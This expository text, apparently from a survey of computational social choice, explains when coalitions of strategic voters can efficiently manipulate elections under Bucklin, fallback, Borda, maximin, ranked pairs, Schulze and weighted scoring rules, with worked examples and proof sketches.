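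*Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner* (2011) pointed out that the complexity of coalitional manipulation with equal votes was still open for many other scoring rules. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor later proved that the problem is easy for every scoring rule that has a fixed maximum number of different point values, however many candidates there are. Plurality, veto and k-approval use two values. With three or more, a single number can no longer describe each rival's room, because it matters which places the rival gets.

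Suppose a rule takes 3 points from the candidate in last place, 2 from the candidate just above and none from anyone else. Two manipulators want to elect p, but a leads p by 4 points, and b and c lead by 3 each. Both manipulators must put a second to last, where it loses 2 + 2 = 4 points, and one must put b last while the other puts c last. If either put a last because it is the strongest rival, at least one of the three would stay ahead of p.

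Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm first works out how many times each rival should stand in each kind of place, building up the answer one rival at a time. Dealing in rotation is no longer enough by itself to turn these totals into ballots, so they use Hall's marriage theorem. Under this theorem, a different member can be chosen from each of several sets if any r of the sets contain at least r different members between them. Here each set holds the rivals who still need a certain place, and the chosen members fill one manipulator's ballot. The condition holds again for the next manipulator, and so on until all the ballots are full.

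*Strategic Voting in the Context of Negotiating Teams* (2021) studies a setting beyond ordinary elections, in which voters coordinate their ballots so that a negotiation ends with the candidate they want. The coalition's problem is still easy under k-approval, but it is hard under Borda.

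## Coalitions under Bucklin

Manipulators know before they vote how many places on each ballot earn a point under k-approval, but not under Bucklin, where their own ballots help decide when the count stops. If they give a rival a majority at depth two, the count stops there and third places don't matter. If they spread their second places over several weak rivals, the count may go on to depth three, where their preferred candidate p may do much better or much worse. *Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules* (Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind, 2015) describes Bucklin as an adaptive version of k-approval. A coalition seems to need a separate plan for every depth at which the count might stop.

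Xia and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for coalitional manipulation in a 2008 workshop paper and again in a 2009 conference paper. They used simplified Bucklin, which elects every candidate backed by more than half the voters when the count stops, and asked whether the manipulators can make a chosen candidate p the only winner.

### Why there is only one depth to consider

Suppose the manipulators can cast ballots that make p win alone. If they move p to the top of each of those ballots, rivals who stood above p drop by one place and the others stay where they were. At every depth, p then appears on at least as many ballots as before and no rival appears on more, so p still wins alone. The manipulators therefore lose nothing by all ranking p first.

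Once they do so, they know p's depth. Let there be n nonmanipulators and t manipulators, and let h be (n + t)/2, rounded down, which is the largest number of ballots a candidate can have without passing half. Write B(c, i) for the number of nonmanipulators who rank c in their top i places. Then p passes half at the smallest depth d for which

B(p, d) + t > h,

whatever the manipulators write lower down.

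A rival's count never falls as more places are counted, so a rival who passes half before depth d still has more than half at depth d. Therefore p wins alone exactly when no rival is in the top d places of more than h ballots. The order within the top d places doesn't matter, and neither does the order below them.

The remaining problem is almost the same as the one in the previous section with k = d, since each manipulator in effect approves p and d − 1 rivals. But under d-approval a rival may score up to one point less than p, whereas here it may score at most h, even if every voter ranks p in the top d.

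### The algorithm

1. Rank p first on every manipulator's ballot and find d.
2. If some rival already has B(c, d) > h, stop, because p can't win alone.
3. Otherwise compute each rival's room, room(c) = min(t, h − B(c, d)).
4. If the rooms add up to less than (d − 1)t, stop, because p can't win alone.
5. Otherwise fill places 2 to d of the manipulators' ballots by dealing out rivals in rotation, none more often than their room allows. Complete the ballots in any order.

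Suppose five nonmanipulators choose among p, a, b, c and e, and their ballots begin a > p, a > b, p > c, b > a and c > e > b. Two manipulators have the true ranking p > a > b > c > e. With seven voters, a majority is four, so h = 3. If the manipulators vote honestly, no candidate has four first places. At depth two, p has four ballots and a has five. Simplified Bucklin leaves p and a tied, and full Bucklin elects a.

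The algorithm starts from p's position. One nonmanipulator ranks p first and two rank p in the top two. With the manipulators' votes added, p is first on three ballots and in the top two on four, so d = 2.

| Rival | Top-two places from the nonmanipulators | Room |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 2 |

The rooms add up to 4, and the manipulators have only (2 − 1) × 2 = 2 second places to fill. One manipulator can vote p > b and the other p > c, both ranking a lower. Candidate p is then in the top two places on four ballots, a, b and c on three each, and e on one, so p wins alone.

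Now suppose that e withdraws. The fifth voter's second place goes to b, and the rivals' counts become 3 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c. They have room for 0, 0 and 1 more, but the manipulators still have two second places to fill, so some rival will reach four ballots and p can't win alone. No remaining candidate has moved relative to p on any ballot. The coalition fails because it has lost a harmless candidate to put in second place.

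### Proof and running time

If the algorithm stops at step 2, a rival has more than half at depth d without any help from the manipulators. If it stops at step 4, the manipulators must fill (d − 1)t places with rivals whose rooms add up to less than that, so whenever they all rank p first, some rival c gets more places than its room. Since c can get at most t places from the manipulators, its room must be smaller than t and therefore equal to h − B(c, d). Exceeding that room puts c past half at depth d. In both cases p doesn't win alone, and ranking p lower doesn't help the coalition.

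When the algorithm reaches step 5, dealing in rotation produces valid ballots, as it does under k-approval. At depth d, p has more than h ballots and no rival does, so p wins alone.

The workshop paper gives a running time on the order of mn + nt + mt steps for m candidates. With 20 candidates, 1,000 nonmanipulators and 50 manipulators, these terms add up to 71,000.

### A larger coalition can do worse

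Xia and colleagues add that the size of the smallest successful coalition is easy to find. A coalition with t > n gives p a majority of first places, so running the algorithm for t = 1, 2 and so on up to n + 1 is enough.

Skipping sizes isn't safe, though. For example, three nonmanipulators might cast the ballots a > p > b, a > p > b and b > p > a.

| Manipulators | Ballots needed for a majority | Room for a and b | Second places to fill | Can p win alone? |
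|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 + 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 + 1 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 1 + 2 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | not needed, since p wins at depth one | 0 | yes |

One manipulator succeeds by voting p > b > a. If a second manipulator joins, a majority is still three, but she also has to rank a or b second, which gives one of them a majority. Under simplified Bucklin, these two would therefore do better if one of them did not vote. Under plurality, veto and k-approval, a successful coalition can always add another member and still succeed, because each extra ballot can give p one point and no rival more than one.

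### Full Bucklin and ties

Xia and colleagues ignored the size of the majority "for simplicity", and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) still defines Bucklin this way.

Under the full rule, a rival may pass half at depth d as long as p has more ballots there. But a rival who passes half at depth d − 1 ends the count before p can win. The coalition therefore has to watch two depths. Under simplified Bucklin, a coalition content with a tie has to watch only depth d − 1, because a rival who passes half at the same depth as p merely shares the win. With p first on all the manipulators' ballots, the limits on each rival are these:

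| Rule and goal | Most ballots at depth d − 1 | Most ballots at depth d |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified, p alone | h | h |
| Simplified, p ties or better | h | no limit |
| Full, p alone | h | one fewer than p |
| Full, p ties or better | h | as many as p |

Everyone who wins under full Bucklin also wins under simplified Bucklin, but not the other way round. The full rule is therefore never harder to manipulate for a coalition that wants p to win alone, and it is sometimes easier. In the election with three nonmanipulators, the coalition of two fails under the simplified rule but succeeds under the full one, because p has all five ballots at depth two and the manipulators can keep each rival to at most three. For a coalition content with a tie, the simplified rule is never harder and sometimes easier. After e withdraws in the first example, p ties under simplified Bucklin whomever the manipulators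 rank second. Under full Bucklin they have to choose more carefully, because if both rank a second, a wins by five ballots to four.

Faliszewski, Reisch and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*, adapted the algorithm to the full rule by giving each rival two rooms. Let q = B(p, d) + t be p's final count at depth d. If p has to win alone, then

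total room(c) = min(t, q − 1 − B(c, d))

early room(c) = min(total room(c), h − B(c, d − 1)).

The total room limits how often c may appear in places 2 to d, and the early room does the same for places 2 to d − 1. If d = 1, p has a majority of first places and wins at once. Otherwise, the coalition succeeds if and only if no room is negative, the total rooms add up to at least (d − 1)t, and the early rooms add up to at least (d − 2)t.

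Both limits matter in an election with two manipulators, as before, and five nonmanipulators whose ballots begin a > b > p, a > b > p, a > c > p, b > c > e and p > e > a. A majority is four and h = 3. When both manipulators rank p first, p has three ballots at depths one and two and six at depth three, so d = 3 and q = 6.

| Rival | In the top two | In the top three | Early room | Total room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
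| a | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The early rooms add up to 3, enough for the two second places, and the total rooms add up to 7, enough for all four places to fill. The coalition can therefore vote p > c > a and p > e > b. Nobody passes half at depth two, and at depth three p wins with six ballots to a's five. If either manipulator ranked candidate a second instead of third, a would pass half at depth two and win. Under simplified Bucklin, p could not win alone here, because a already has four ballots at depth three.

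The routine that Faliszewski and colleagues give for filling in the ballots can list the same rival twice on one ballot. It fills places 2 to d − 1 and then place d without checking whether a rival is already on the ballot. If it takes the rivals of this example in the order c, e, a, b, it produces p > c > c and p > e > e. Swapping the two third places repairs these ballots. The test itself is correct, because valid ballots always exist when it returns "yes".

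To see why, first decide how often each rival will stand in places 2 to d − 1, within the early rooms. These places use up (d − 2)t of the total rooms, so at least t remain for the d-th places. Now write the d-th places on the ballots and fill in the earlier ones. By an extension of Hall's marriage theorem, this can fail only if some group of rivals needs more of the earlier places than the ballots can offer it. There are two cases:

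- The group has at most d − 2 members. Each ballot then has space for all of them, except one who already stands in its d-th place. A rival with y of the d-th places can go on t − y other ballots, and needs no more than that, because the total room is at most t.
- The group has more than d − 2 members. Even without the rival in the d-th place, there are enough of them to fill all the earlier places on every ballot, and the group can't need more places than there are.

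Faliszewski and colleagues give a running time on the order of m² + nm. The m² term comes from a table of every candidate's count at every depth, and the nm term comes from reading the ballots to fill it. The number of manipulators doesn't appear because the answer is immediately "yes" if they outnumber the other voters.

Stopping a candidate w from winning takes less work. For each other candidate x, the manipulators rank x first and w last, fill the places between in any order, and check whether x finishes ahead of w. The order in between does not matter because a candidate's depth and count depend only on where voters rank that candidate. In a short conference version of the paper, Faliszewski, Reisch and colleagues (2014) confirm that their results for both aims hold whether a candidate must win alone or may tie for first.

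### Fallback voting

The coalition's difficulties under Bucklin all come from having to rank somebody below p. Schlotter and colleagues describe the same feature from the honest voter's side: as the count goes deeper, it may credit a voter's ballot to candidates she doesn't approve of. *Fallback voting* removes this feature. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, define it as follows:

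1. Each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and ranks only those.
2. The count goes down the ballots one depth at a time, as under Bucklin. A ballot that has run out of names gives nobody any further support.
3. At the first depth where someone has the support of more than half of all the voters, the candidate with the most support wins.
4. If nobody has passed half when all the ballots have run out, the candidate with the most approvals wins.

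A simplified version elects everyone who has passed half at step 3. Bucklin is the special case in which every voter approves everybody.

The system historically called Bucklin voting was arguably fallback voting. Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues (2011), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*, report that Grand Junction, Colorado, used James W. Bucklin's system from 1909 to 1922, and that many other American cities adopted "Bucklin voting" between 1910 and 1917. They write that those cities in fact used fallback voting. Brams and Sanver also note that Bucklin treated candidates a voter left unranked as disapproved.

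Under fallback voting the coalition needs no counting test. Every member approves only p, and if that doesn't elect p, no other coalition ballots will. To see why, take any coalition ballots that elect p, move p to the top of each and delete every other name. At each depth, p now has at least as much support as before, and no rival has more than before. If p won by passing half, p still does so at the same depth or earlier, and no rival has gained on p. If p won on approvals because nobody passed half, the rivals still don't pass half, and p either passes half or still has the most approvals.

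An example from Brams and Sanver, with one candidate renamed, shows the effect. Three voters approve a > b, two approve only c, and two approve e > b. No candidate has the four first places needed for a majority, so the count moves to second places and b wins with five approvals. If the three voters who rank a first leave b off their ballots, no candidate reaches a majority, and a wins with three approvals to two for each of the others.

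The two supporters of c also prefer a to b. Brams and Sanver assume that voters honestly rank the candidates they approve. Under that assumption, the two can vote c > a, which gives a and b five ballots each. Without it, they can approve a alone, which gives a five first places and an outright win.

Faliszewski and colleagues conclude that coalitional manipulation with equal votes is easy under fallback voting, both to elect a candidate and to stop one. Bucklin is a special case of fallback voting, but this result doesn't imply that manipulation is easy under Bucklin, because a ballot that names only p isn't a legal Bucklin ballot. The manipulators must also decide where to rank p's rivals. They can do this by counting when votes are equal, but when their votes have different weights, manipulation becomes NP-complete under Bucklin and stays easy under fallback voting.

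## Why the same task is hard under Borda, maximin and ranked pairs

Under k-approval and Bucklin, valid ballots can always produce totals that pass the counting tests. Under Borda and maximin, a plan can work against each rival considered separately, yet no set of rankings may be able to carry it out. Under ranked pairs, this kind of problem arises even with a single manipulating voter.

### Borda

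With seven candidates, a Borda ballot gives out 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, each exactly once. Suppose three nonmanipulators have voted:

- a > f > b > e > c > p > d
- b > e > c > d > a > p > f
- c > d > a > f > b > p > e

Candidates a, b and c have 12 points each, d, e and f have 8 each, and p has 3. Two manipulators who rank p first bring p to 15. Each rival's gap, the number of points it can still take without overtaking p, is therefore 3 for a, b and c, and 7 for d, e and f. The gaps add up to 30. Each manipulator has to give the rivals a total of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15 points, so the two together also give out 30.

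So the totals fit, but only if every rival gets exactly as many points as their gap. The rival who gets 0 points from manipulator 1 needs 3 from manipulator 2, since nobody can get 7 points from one ballot. The rival who gets 4 points from manipulator 1 already has more than 3, so they must finish with 7 and also need 3 from manipulator 2. But manipulator 2 can give 3 points to only one candidate, so the coalition fails.

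If the third voter swaps c and d, their gaps become 4 and 6. The coalition then succeeds with the votes p > d > c > f > e > b > a and p > e > f > a > b > d > c, and all seven candidates finish with 15 points.

This example is based on a number-matching problem. Given q whole numbers that add up to q(q + 1), the problem is to decide whether the numbers 1 to q can be written once in each of two rows, in some order, so that each column adds up to the number given for it. This is impossible for the column sums 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, by the argument above with every point value raised by one. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved that the problem is NP-complete in a 2004 paper on scheduling.

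Two groups independently used it in 2011 to prove that Borda is hard for two manipulators. In the version by Davies and colleagues, there are q rivals whose gaps are the given column sums, plus two more candidates:

1. One extra rival has a gap of 0, so both manipulators must put this rival last.
2. The other extra candidate is so far behind that they can't threaten p. Both manipulators must put them second, because the gaps of the q ordinary rivals add up to only q(q + 1), the least that those rivals can receive from the remaining places.
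3. That leaves the points 1 to q on each ballot for the q ordinary rivals, and each of them must get exactly their gap.

The two ballots are then the two rows of the number problem, and p can win exactly when the rows exist.

Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, used the same matching problem but built the other voters' ballots differently. Davies and colleagues let the number of nonmanipulators grow with the numbers in the problem, whereas Betzler and colleagues needed only three but added many harmless candidates. Borda manipulation is therefore hard with five voters in total, provided that the number of candidates can grow.

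For fixed coalitions of three or more, Betzler and colleagues had no complete proof. Their argument would carry over if the matching problem stayed hard with three or more rows, which Yu had believed he could prove. He died in 2002 without publishing a proof. (Surveys usually list Borda as hard for "two or more" manipulators. This is certainly right when the size of the coalition is part of the input, since two is then one of the cases.)

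A counting test exists for Borda, but it leaves a range of elections undecided. With two manipulators, the j smallest gaps must add up to at least j(j − 1) for every j, because the two ballots give any j rivals at least that many points in total. Betzler and colleagues also proved that the coalition always succeeds if these sums reach 1.5 × j(j − 1) for every j. In the example, the sums are 3, 6, 9, 16, 23 and 30, so the coalition meets the first test's minimums of 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30, but it still can't make its candidate win.

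Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm for rules with a fixed number of point values also scales badly under Borda, because it has to track how many places of each value the manipulators have used. With two manipulators and twenty candidates, Borda has nineteen values below the top one, each used zero, one or two times, which makes 3¹⁹, or more than a billion, combinations. Each additional candidate triples the number.

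*Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* calls it "extremely unlikely" that every rule with a growing number of point values is hard, because the same method takes only slightly more than polynomial time when the values are small and grow slowly enough. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjecture that some scoring rules are neither easy nor NP-complete, which would mean that no clean line divides the two groups.

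### Maximin

Under maximin, a candidate's score depends only on their worst head-to-head contest, so to keep a rival's score low, the coalition needs just one other candidate who beats that rival heavily. But a coalition member can't choose their vote in each contest separately, because a ballot that ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c.

Since every voter ranks everyone, we can compare worst margins instead of vote counts. Suppose that after the nonmanipulators have voted,

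- p loses to each of a, b, c and d by 8 votes,
- a loses to d by 8, and c loses to b by 8,
- b loses to a by 6, and d loses to c by 6,
- and the remaining contests are tied.

Two manipulators who rank p first reduce p's worst defeat to 6. For p to win alone, each rival needs a defeat by more than 6. Rivals b and d get one only if both manipulators rank a above b and c above d. Rivals a and c start with larger defeats, so only one manipulator needs to rank d above a, and only one needs to rank b above c.

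No single ranking does all of this, because it would need a above b, b above c, c above d and d above a. But the two manipulators can do it together by casting p > a > b > c > d and p > c > d > a > b. Every rival then loses a pairwise contest by 8, and p wins alone. If both manipulators cast the same ballot, the rival ranked highest on it ties or beats p.

Xia and colleagues used this pattern to prove that maximin is hard to manipulate for any fixed number of manipulators of two or more. They start from a network of one-way roads with two starting points, each with its own destination. Deciding whether one can travel from each start to its destination by routes that share no junction is NP-complete. In the proof, each junction becomes a rival, and a road from s to t becomes a defeat of t by s that is just large enough if every manipulator ranks s above t. Two further defeats, like those of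 a and c in the example, need only one helpful ballot.

For p to win alone, every rival must have a large enough defeat. Start at any rival, go to the candidate who inflicts that defeat, then to the one who defeats that candidate, and so on. Because there are finitely many rivals, this walk eventually forms a circle. The circle cannot consist only of roads, because every ballot would have to rank each member above the next all the way round. It cannot contain just one of the two special defeats either, because the ballot that helps with that defeat would still have to contain the whole circle. It must therefore contain both, and cutting it at those two defeats leaves two routes with no junction in common. Conversely, if such routes exist, the manipulators can make p win alone if all but one of them rank the first route above the second and the remaining one ranks the second above the first.

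A lone manipulator can't divide the contests among several ballots in this way, which fits with the fact that the greedy procedure works for one voter.

### Ranked pairs and Copeland

Ranked pairs locks in the largest pairwise victories first. A single ballot changes each margin by only one vote, but that can decide which of two nearly equal victories the rule locks in first, and that victory can exclude the other.

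In their workshop paper, Xia and colleagues translate 3-SAT, the logic puzzle with three items in each clause, into such an election. Each clause gets a rival who beats p by 20 votes, or 19 once the manipulator ranks p first. The rule skips this result, and p is safe, only if a chain of results leading from p to the rival is already in place. Each of the clause's three items offers one such chain. Its links have margins of 30, which the manipulator can't affect, except for one link with a margin of 20.

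If she raises that link to 21, the rule fixes it before the threat to p. If she lets it fall to 19, the rule may reach it too late to block the threat. But the weak links for x and not-x contradict each other, given the strong links around them, so the rule can fix only one, and she in effect has to choose whether x is true. Candidate p wins alone exactly when her choices make at least one item true in every clause.

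This proof needs only one manipulator, and adding more doesn't help. Under ranked pairs, any coalition that can succeed can do so with all its members casting the same ballot. Xia and colleagues used this to show that even roughly estimating the coalition size needed is NP-hard. If N is the size of the input, it is hard to distinguish elections where one manipulator suffices from elections that need almost N (more precisely, N^(1 − ε) for any fixed ε > 0).

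Conitzer and Walsh record that Copeland was the first rule found to be easy for one manipulator and hard for two. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved this in 2008 for versions of the rule that differ in how many points a tied contest gives. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, sketch one of the proofs. It starts from the problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-member sets cover every element exactly once. Each element and each set becomes a candidate. The manipulators have to make the element candidates lose contests to set candidates without giving any set candidate enough points to overtake their preferred candidate p.

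These proofs don't work for the usual version of Copeland, where a tie is worth half a point, and Menton and Singh listed its complexity as open. Conitzer and Walsh's later table lists it as easy for coalitions to manipulate, but their text includes Copeland among the rules that are hard for two manipulators, so their chapter doesn't settle whether it is easy or hard.

### The results side by side

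The comparison also includes five other rules. *Plurality with runoff* holds a head-to-head contest between the two candidates with the most first places. A *cup* is a knockout tournament of head-to-head contests with a fixed schedule. *Black's rule* elects the candidate who beats all others head to head, if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner. *Baldwin's rule* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, while *Nanson's rule* repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score.

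The table gives the results for equal votes, full information and a number of candidates that can grow.

| Rule | One manipulator | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, k-approval | easy | easy |
| Bucklin, fallback | easy | easy |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | easy |
| Cup | easy | easy |
| Schulze | easy | easy |
| Borda, Black | easy | hard |
| Maximin | easy | hard |
| Copeland, tie not worth half a point | easy | hard |
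| Copeland, tie worth half a point | easy | open in 2011 |
| Nanson, Baldwin | hard | hard |
| Ranked pairs | hard | hard |
| STV, second-order Copeland | hard | hard |

Davies and colleagues proved the results for Nanson and Baldwin. Both rules use only Borda scores, but eliminating candidates changes the scores of those who remain, so a ballot that helps a manipulator in one round may hurt them in the next. The University of Adelaide has used one or the other of these rules since 1968.

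### Do simple ballots make manipulation easy?

Plurality, veto and k-approval only divide each ranking into two groups, and Bucklin does the same once the coalition knows the depth. Borda, maximin and ranked pairs use the whole ranking. This difference suggests, but does not prove, that a rule is easy to manipulate when it ignores most of each ballot.

Schulze's rule, which Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation use, doesn't fit this explanation. It also uses all the head-to-head margins, but Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) proved in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* that it is easy for a coalition of any size to manipulate. The rule compares chains of contests between candidates, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. Candidate x wins if, for every other candidate y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y to x.

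The main step in their proof shows that the manipulators never need to cast different ballots, as they do under maximin. Suppose some set of coalition ballots makes p a winner. We can choose a strongest chain from p to each rival so that together the chains form a tree, then write one ranking in which every chain runs downward and rivals with stronger chains back to p stand higher. If all the manipulators cast this ballot, no chosen chain from p becomes weaker, and no rival's chain back to p becomes stronger than that rival's strongest chain was before, so p still wins. The coalition therefore needs only one ballot, which Gaspers and colleagues show how to find in polynomial time.

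A rule isn't necessarily easy to manipulate just because one common ballot is enough. Under ranked pairs, too, a coalition can always vote identically, but the common ballot is hard to find.

The cup, a knockout tournament, is easy to manipulate for a simpler reason. With 20 candidates, a ranking settles 190 pairwise comparisons, but the cup uses only 19 of them. The manipulators can work up from the first round, listing who could win each part of the tournament. A candidate can win a match if they can reach it and, with the whole coalition's support, can beat someone who can reach it from the other side. The plans for separate matches always fit on one ballot because each loser drops out for good. The winners and losers therefore form a tree, and some ranking puts every winner above the candidate they beat.

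In the easy cases, as far as one can generalise, the coalition can make its decisions separately and still combine them into valid ballots. This describes the known algorithms but doesn't provide a test for new rules. We also can't tell whether a rule is easy to manipulate from how quickly its winner can be computed. Menton and Singh's survey is about rules that are easy to count but hard for coalitions of a fixed size to manipulate.

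### Were the easy results a surprise?

For a single voter, hardly, because the 1989 theorem of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick already covers plurality, veto, k-approval and Bucklin.

The result for a single manipulator doesn't cover coalitions. Borda and maximin meet its conditions, as Bucklin does, but manipulation by a coalition is hard under Borda and maximin, as Zuckerman and colleagues correctly conjectured in 2008. So specialists didn't expect every rule that is easy for one manipulator to be easy for a coalition.

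In 2008, Xia and colleagues found it "quite surprising" that so few results existed for coalitions with equal votes. In the 2009 version, they softened this to "not completely surprising", because the problem had turned out to be mathematically unwieldy. They did call the difficulty of estimating the coalition size under ranked pairs surprising, but they made no such remark about the fast algorithm for Bucklin. Conitzer and Walsh find it intriguing that Borda, maximin, Copeland and Black all become hard to manipulate with just two manipulators.

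Xia and colleagues wrote in June 2010 that nobody had previously found a scoring rule that was hard for a coalition to manipulate when all votes count equally, although researchers had believed for years that Borda was one. They gave the first example, a rule resembling Borda that they constructed for the purpose. Proofs that Borda itself is hard followed the next year.

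## What changes when votes have different weights

Plurality, veto, k-approval and Bucklin are easy for a coalition to manipulate when its votes have equal weight. When the weights differ, only plurality stays easy. Manipulation becomes NP-complete for veto and Bucklin with as few as three candidates, and for k-approval with any k of at least two when there are more than k candidates.

Every county in New York State outside New York City once used weighted votes in local government, typically because its localities differed in size (Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2005, *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*).

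Weights make the problem harder because the manipulators are no longer interchangeable. Suppose there are three candidates, p, a and b, and all t manipulators rank p first. If their votes have equal weight, they only have to decide how many of them rank a second, which gives t + 1 possibilities. If their weights differ, it also matters which of them do, and there can be 2ᵗ possibilities. With 50 manipulators, there are 51 possibilities when the weights are equal and there can be more than 10¹⁵ when they differ.

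Under plurality, the difference in weights doesn't matter. All the manipulators vote for p, and the result is the same as if one voter had cast their combined weight. If p still doesn't win, voting differently wouldn't have helped.

### Why counting is no longer enough

Under veto with equal votes, a coalition only has to check that it has enough vetoes to bring every rival up to p's number. Suppose p has 5 vetoes from the other voters, and a and b have none. The coalition needs 10 vetoes, so 12 manipulators of weight 1 can make p win with 2 to spare.

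Three manipulators with weights 2, 4 and 6 also have a total weight of 12. If the first two veto a and the third vetoes b, each rival ends with 6 vetoes and p wins with 5. If the weights are 2, 2 and 8, the total is still 12, but the coalition fails because the heaviest manipulator can veto only one rival and the other two can give the second rival at most 4 vetoes.

Under k-approval, too, manipulators can fail even when the rivals have enough room in total. A rival's room here is the weight of further approvals they can take without stopping p from winning. Suppose there are four candidates, a, b, c and p, and the rule is 2-approval. Nonmanipulators with a total weight of 3 approve a and c, and others with a total weight of 3 approve b and c. The manipulators have a total weight of 6 and all approve p, who finishes on 6. Candidate c is already on 6 and has no room, while a and b have room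 for 3 each. The total room is 6, exactly the weight of the manipulators' second approvals. Manipulators with weights 1, 2 and 3 can fit these in. Manipulators with weights 1, 1 and 4 can't, because the one with weight 4 has to approve a rival and no rival has room for 4.

With equal votes, the coalition could deal out approvals one at a time, so any totals within the rooms were possible. A voter of weight 4 gives all 4 points to each candidate she approves and can't divide them. The counting test can therefore still prove that a weighted coalition will fail, but it can no longer prove that one will succeed. (If every manipulator has the same weight, say 5, the test works again once the coalition divides each room by 5 and rounds down.)

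### The proof for veto

The manipulators' task resembles a well-known NP-complete problem called PARTITION. Given positive whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ that add up to an even number W, can one divide them into two groups that each add up to W/2? Conitzer and Walsh translate it into a veto election with candidates p, a and b:

- One nonmanipulator of weight W − 1 vetoes p.
- For each number wᵢ there is a manipulator of weight 2wᵢ.

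If the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, the manipulators in one group veto a and those in the other veto b. Each rival then gets 2 × W/2 = W vetoes, one more than p, so p wins alone.

If the numbers can't be divided evenly, one of the two groups adds up to at most W/2 − 1, however the manipulators split. The rival this group vetoes gets at most W − 2 vetoes and finishes ahead of p. Vetoing p instead would only hurt p. So p can win exactly when an even division exists, and a fast method for deciding whether the coalition can make p win would also solve PARTITION.

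The two veto elections above come from this translation. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, W is 6, so the nonmanipulator has weight 5 and the manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 6. They succeed because 1 + 2 = 3. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 also add up to 6 but can't be divided into two groups that each add up to 3, so the manipulators with weights 2, 2 and 8 fail.

The manipulators' weights are all even and W − 1 is odd, so p can't tie with a rival vetoed only by the manipulators. The proof therefore holds under both standards of success and any tie-breaking rule.

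It also matters that the nonmanipulator is a single heavy voter. A 50-digit weight takes only 50 digits to write in the problem statement, but listing that many separate voters of weight 1 would be impossible. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra point out that several proofs in the original conference papers by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang went wrong on this point, and that using heavy voters easily repairs them.

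### Which scoring rules become hard

Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra settled the question for every scoring rule. Take a fixed number m of candidates and a rule that gives α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ points. Their theorem is a *dichotomy*, which means that it places every rule on one of two sides:

- If α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ, weighted coalitional manipulation is easy.
- Otherwise it is NP-complete.

Both parts hold whether p must win alone or may tie. A rule is hard to manipulate when it distinguishes among the candidates below a voter's favourite, a feature Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call "diversity of dislike".

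The only rules on the easy side are the trivial rule, which gives every candidate the same number of points, and plurality, along with rules equivalent to it. For example, (5, 2, 2, 2) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) if we subtract 2 from each value and divide by 3, and neither step changes who wins. Veto and Borda are on the hard side when there are at least three candidates. So is k-approval whenever 1 < k < m, because second place earns a point and last place doesn't.

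To prove hardness for more than three candidates, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra choose the other voters' ballots so that each manipulator has only one real decision. Under k-approval, she approves p and k − 2 candidates who are too far behind to threaten p. Her last approval must go to a or b, because giving any other rival more points would stop p from winning. Each of a and b can take at most half of the coalition's total weight, so the manipulators must split into two groups of equal weight. Under other scoring rules, each manipulator decides whether a or b gets the lowest position that still earns more points than last place.

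Several researchers proved the three-candidate case at about the same time. Conitzer and colleagues first proved it for veto and Borda, then for every scoring rule except plurality. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* credits Procaccia and Rosenschein with another independent proof of that case and some others.

The theorem also covers rules defined for any number of candidates. Such a rule is hard to manipulate if it is hard to manipulate for some particular number of candidates. For example, 2-approval is hard to manipulate because with three candidates it is the same as veto, which is hard to manipulate in that case.

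### Bucklin and fallback voting

Bucklin needs its own proof because it is not a scoring rule. In 2013 Faliszewski and colleagues showed that weighted manipulation of Bucklin is NP-complete with four candidates, again by a reduction from PARTITION. In the 2014 journal version, they extended the result to every number of candidates from three up. Both proofs concern full Bucklin, where the size of the majority breaks ties.

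A small election illustrates the three-candidate case. The nonmanipulators have cast four ballots of weight 3 each:

- a > b > p
- b > a > p
- a > p > b
- b > p > a

The manipulators have a total weight of 6 and rank p first. The total weight of all the votes is 18, so a majority is 10. Each candidate has only 6 in first places, so the count goes on to second places. The other voters' second places bring p to 12 and a and b to 9 each. The manipulators' second places add 6 more, and p ties for first place only if neither rival gets more than 3 of that. Manipulators with weights 1, 2 and 3 can split evenly, which leaves all three candidates on 12. If the weights are 1, 1 and 4, one rival reaches at least 13 and p loses.

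Faliszewski and colleagues add two voters of weight 1, who both rank p second, so that the same construction works when p has to win alone.

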